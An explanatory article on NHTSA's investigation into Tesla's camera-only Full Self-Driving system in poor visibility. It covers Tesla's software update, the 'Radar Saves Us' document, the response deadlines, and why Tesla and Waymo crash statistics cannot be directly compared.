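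Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. The update would presumably not have changed the other six.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare, according to NHTSA's closing report on the first phase, which has the same title. The name suggests that the software uses the camera's raw measurements instead of a processed image. That could preserve contrast that processing would discard, but it could not recover detail from a pixel that is already saturated. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description and test results.

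In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA also asked for emails, test records and safety assessments related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla had already submitted the document itself during the first phase of the probe, although Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes the letter as a demand for it. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects what cameras miss, but the title alone does not show this, and Electrek acknowledges that the contents are unknown.

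Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer the letter's 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis, and it appears to have remained open in December 2026. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the case can end without action if NHTSA finds no defect, or lead to a recall.

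The investigation concerns whether Tesla's system recognizes poor visibility and warns the driver in time. It does not show that radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar could plausibly have detected a moving car through fog or dust, but the radar's software might have filtered out a stationary one. The person who died was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik, and people return weak radar echoes.

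Radar might still have helped with the warning. A camera-only car has to detect poor images from the images themselves. If a radar tracks a vehicle ahead that the camera system does not report, the disagreement is separate evidence that the cameras may be impaired. The car could then alert the driver and slow down even if the radar data were too coarse for steering.

### Why the safety records cannot be compared

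Electrek reports that Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 220 million miles. It also reports that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. These figures are not directly comparable, because Waymo's covers only crashes with serious injuries and Tesla's covers crashes more generally. The two services also operate in different places and at different speeds.

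Tesla's robotaxis had driven only 380,000 miles without a safety monitor by mid-2026. Even if they had not crashed once in that distance, the formula used earlier for test distances would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that they crash less than about once every 127,000 miles. Serious injuries are far too rare for 380,000 miles to show much about how often they happen.

Figures for FSD in private cars have other problems. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, so some of the worst crashes may be missing. Outsiders can do little to check the figures, because nearly all of the 55 documents that Land Line found in NHTSA's public file were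 redacted or were requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about federal crash records.

Even a fair comparison between Tesla and Waymo would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies' software and operating areas also differ. Tesla's records from 2021 may isolate it better, since the company then had cars of the same model with and without radar. NHTSA has asked for any comparisons of the system's performance across versions, and for tests in poor visibility from before and after the change. Tesla may ask the agency to keep its answers confidential.
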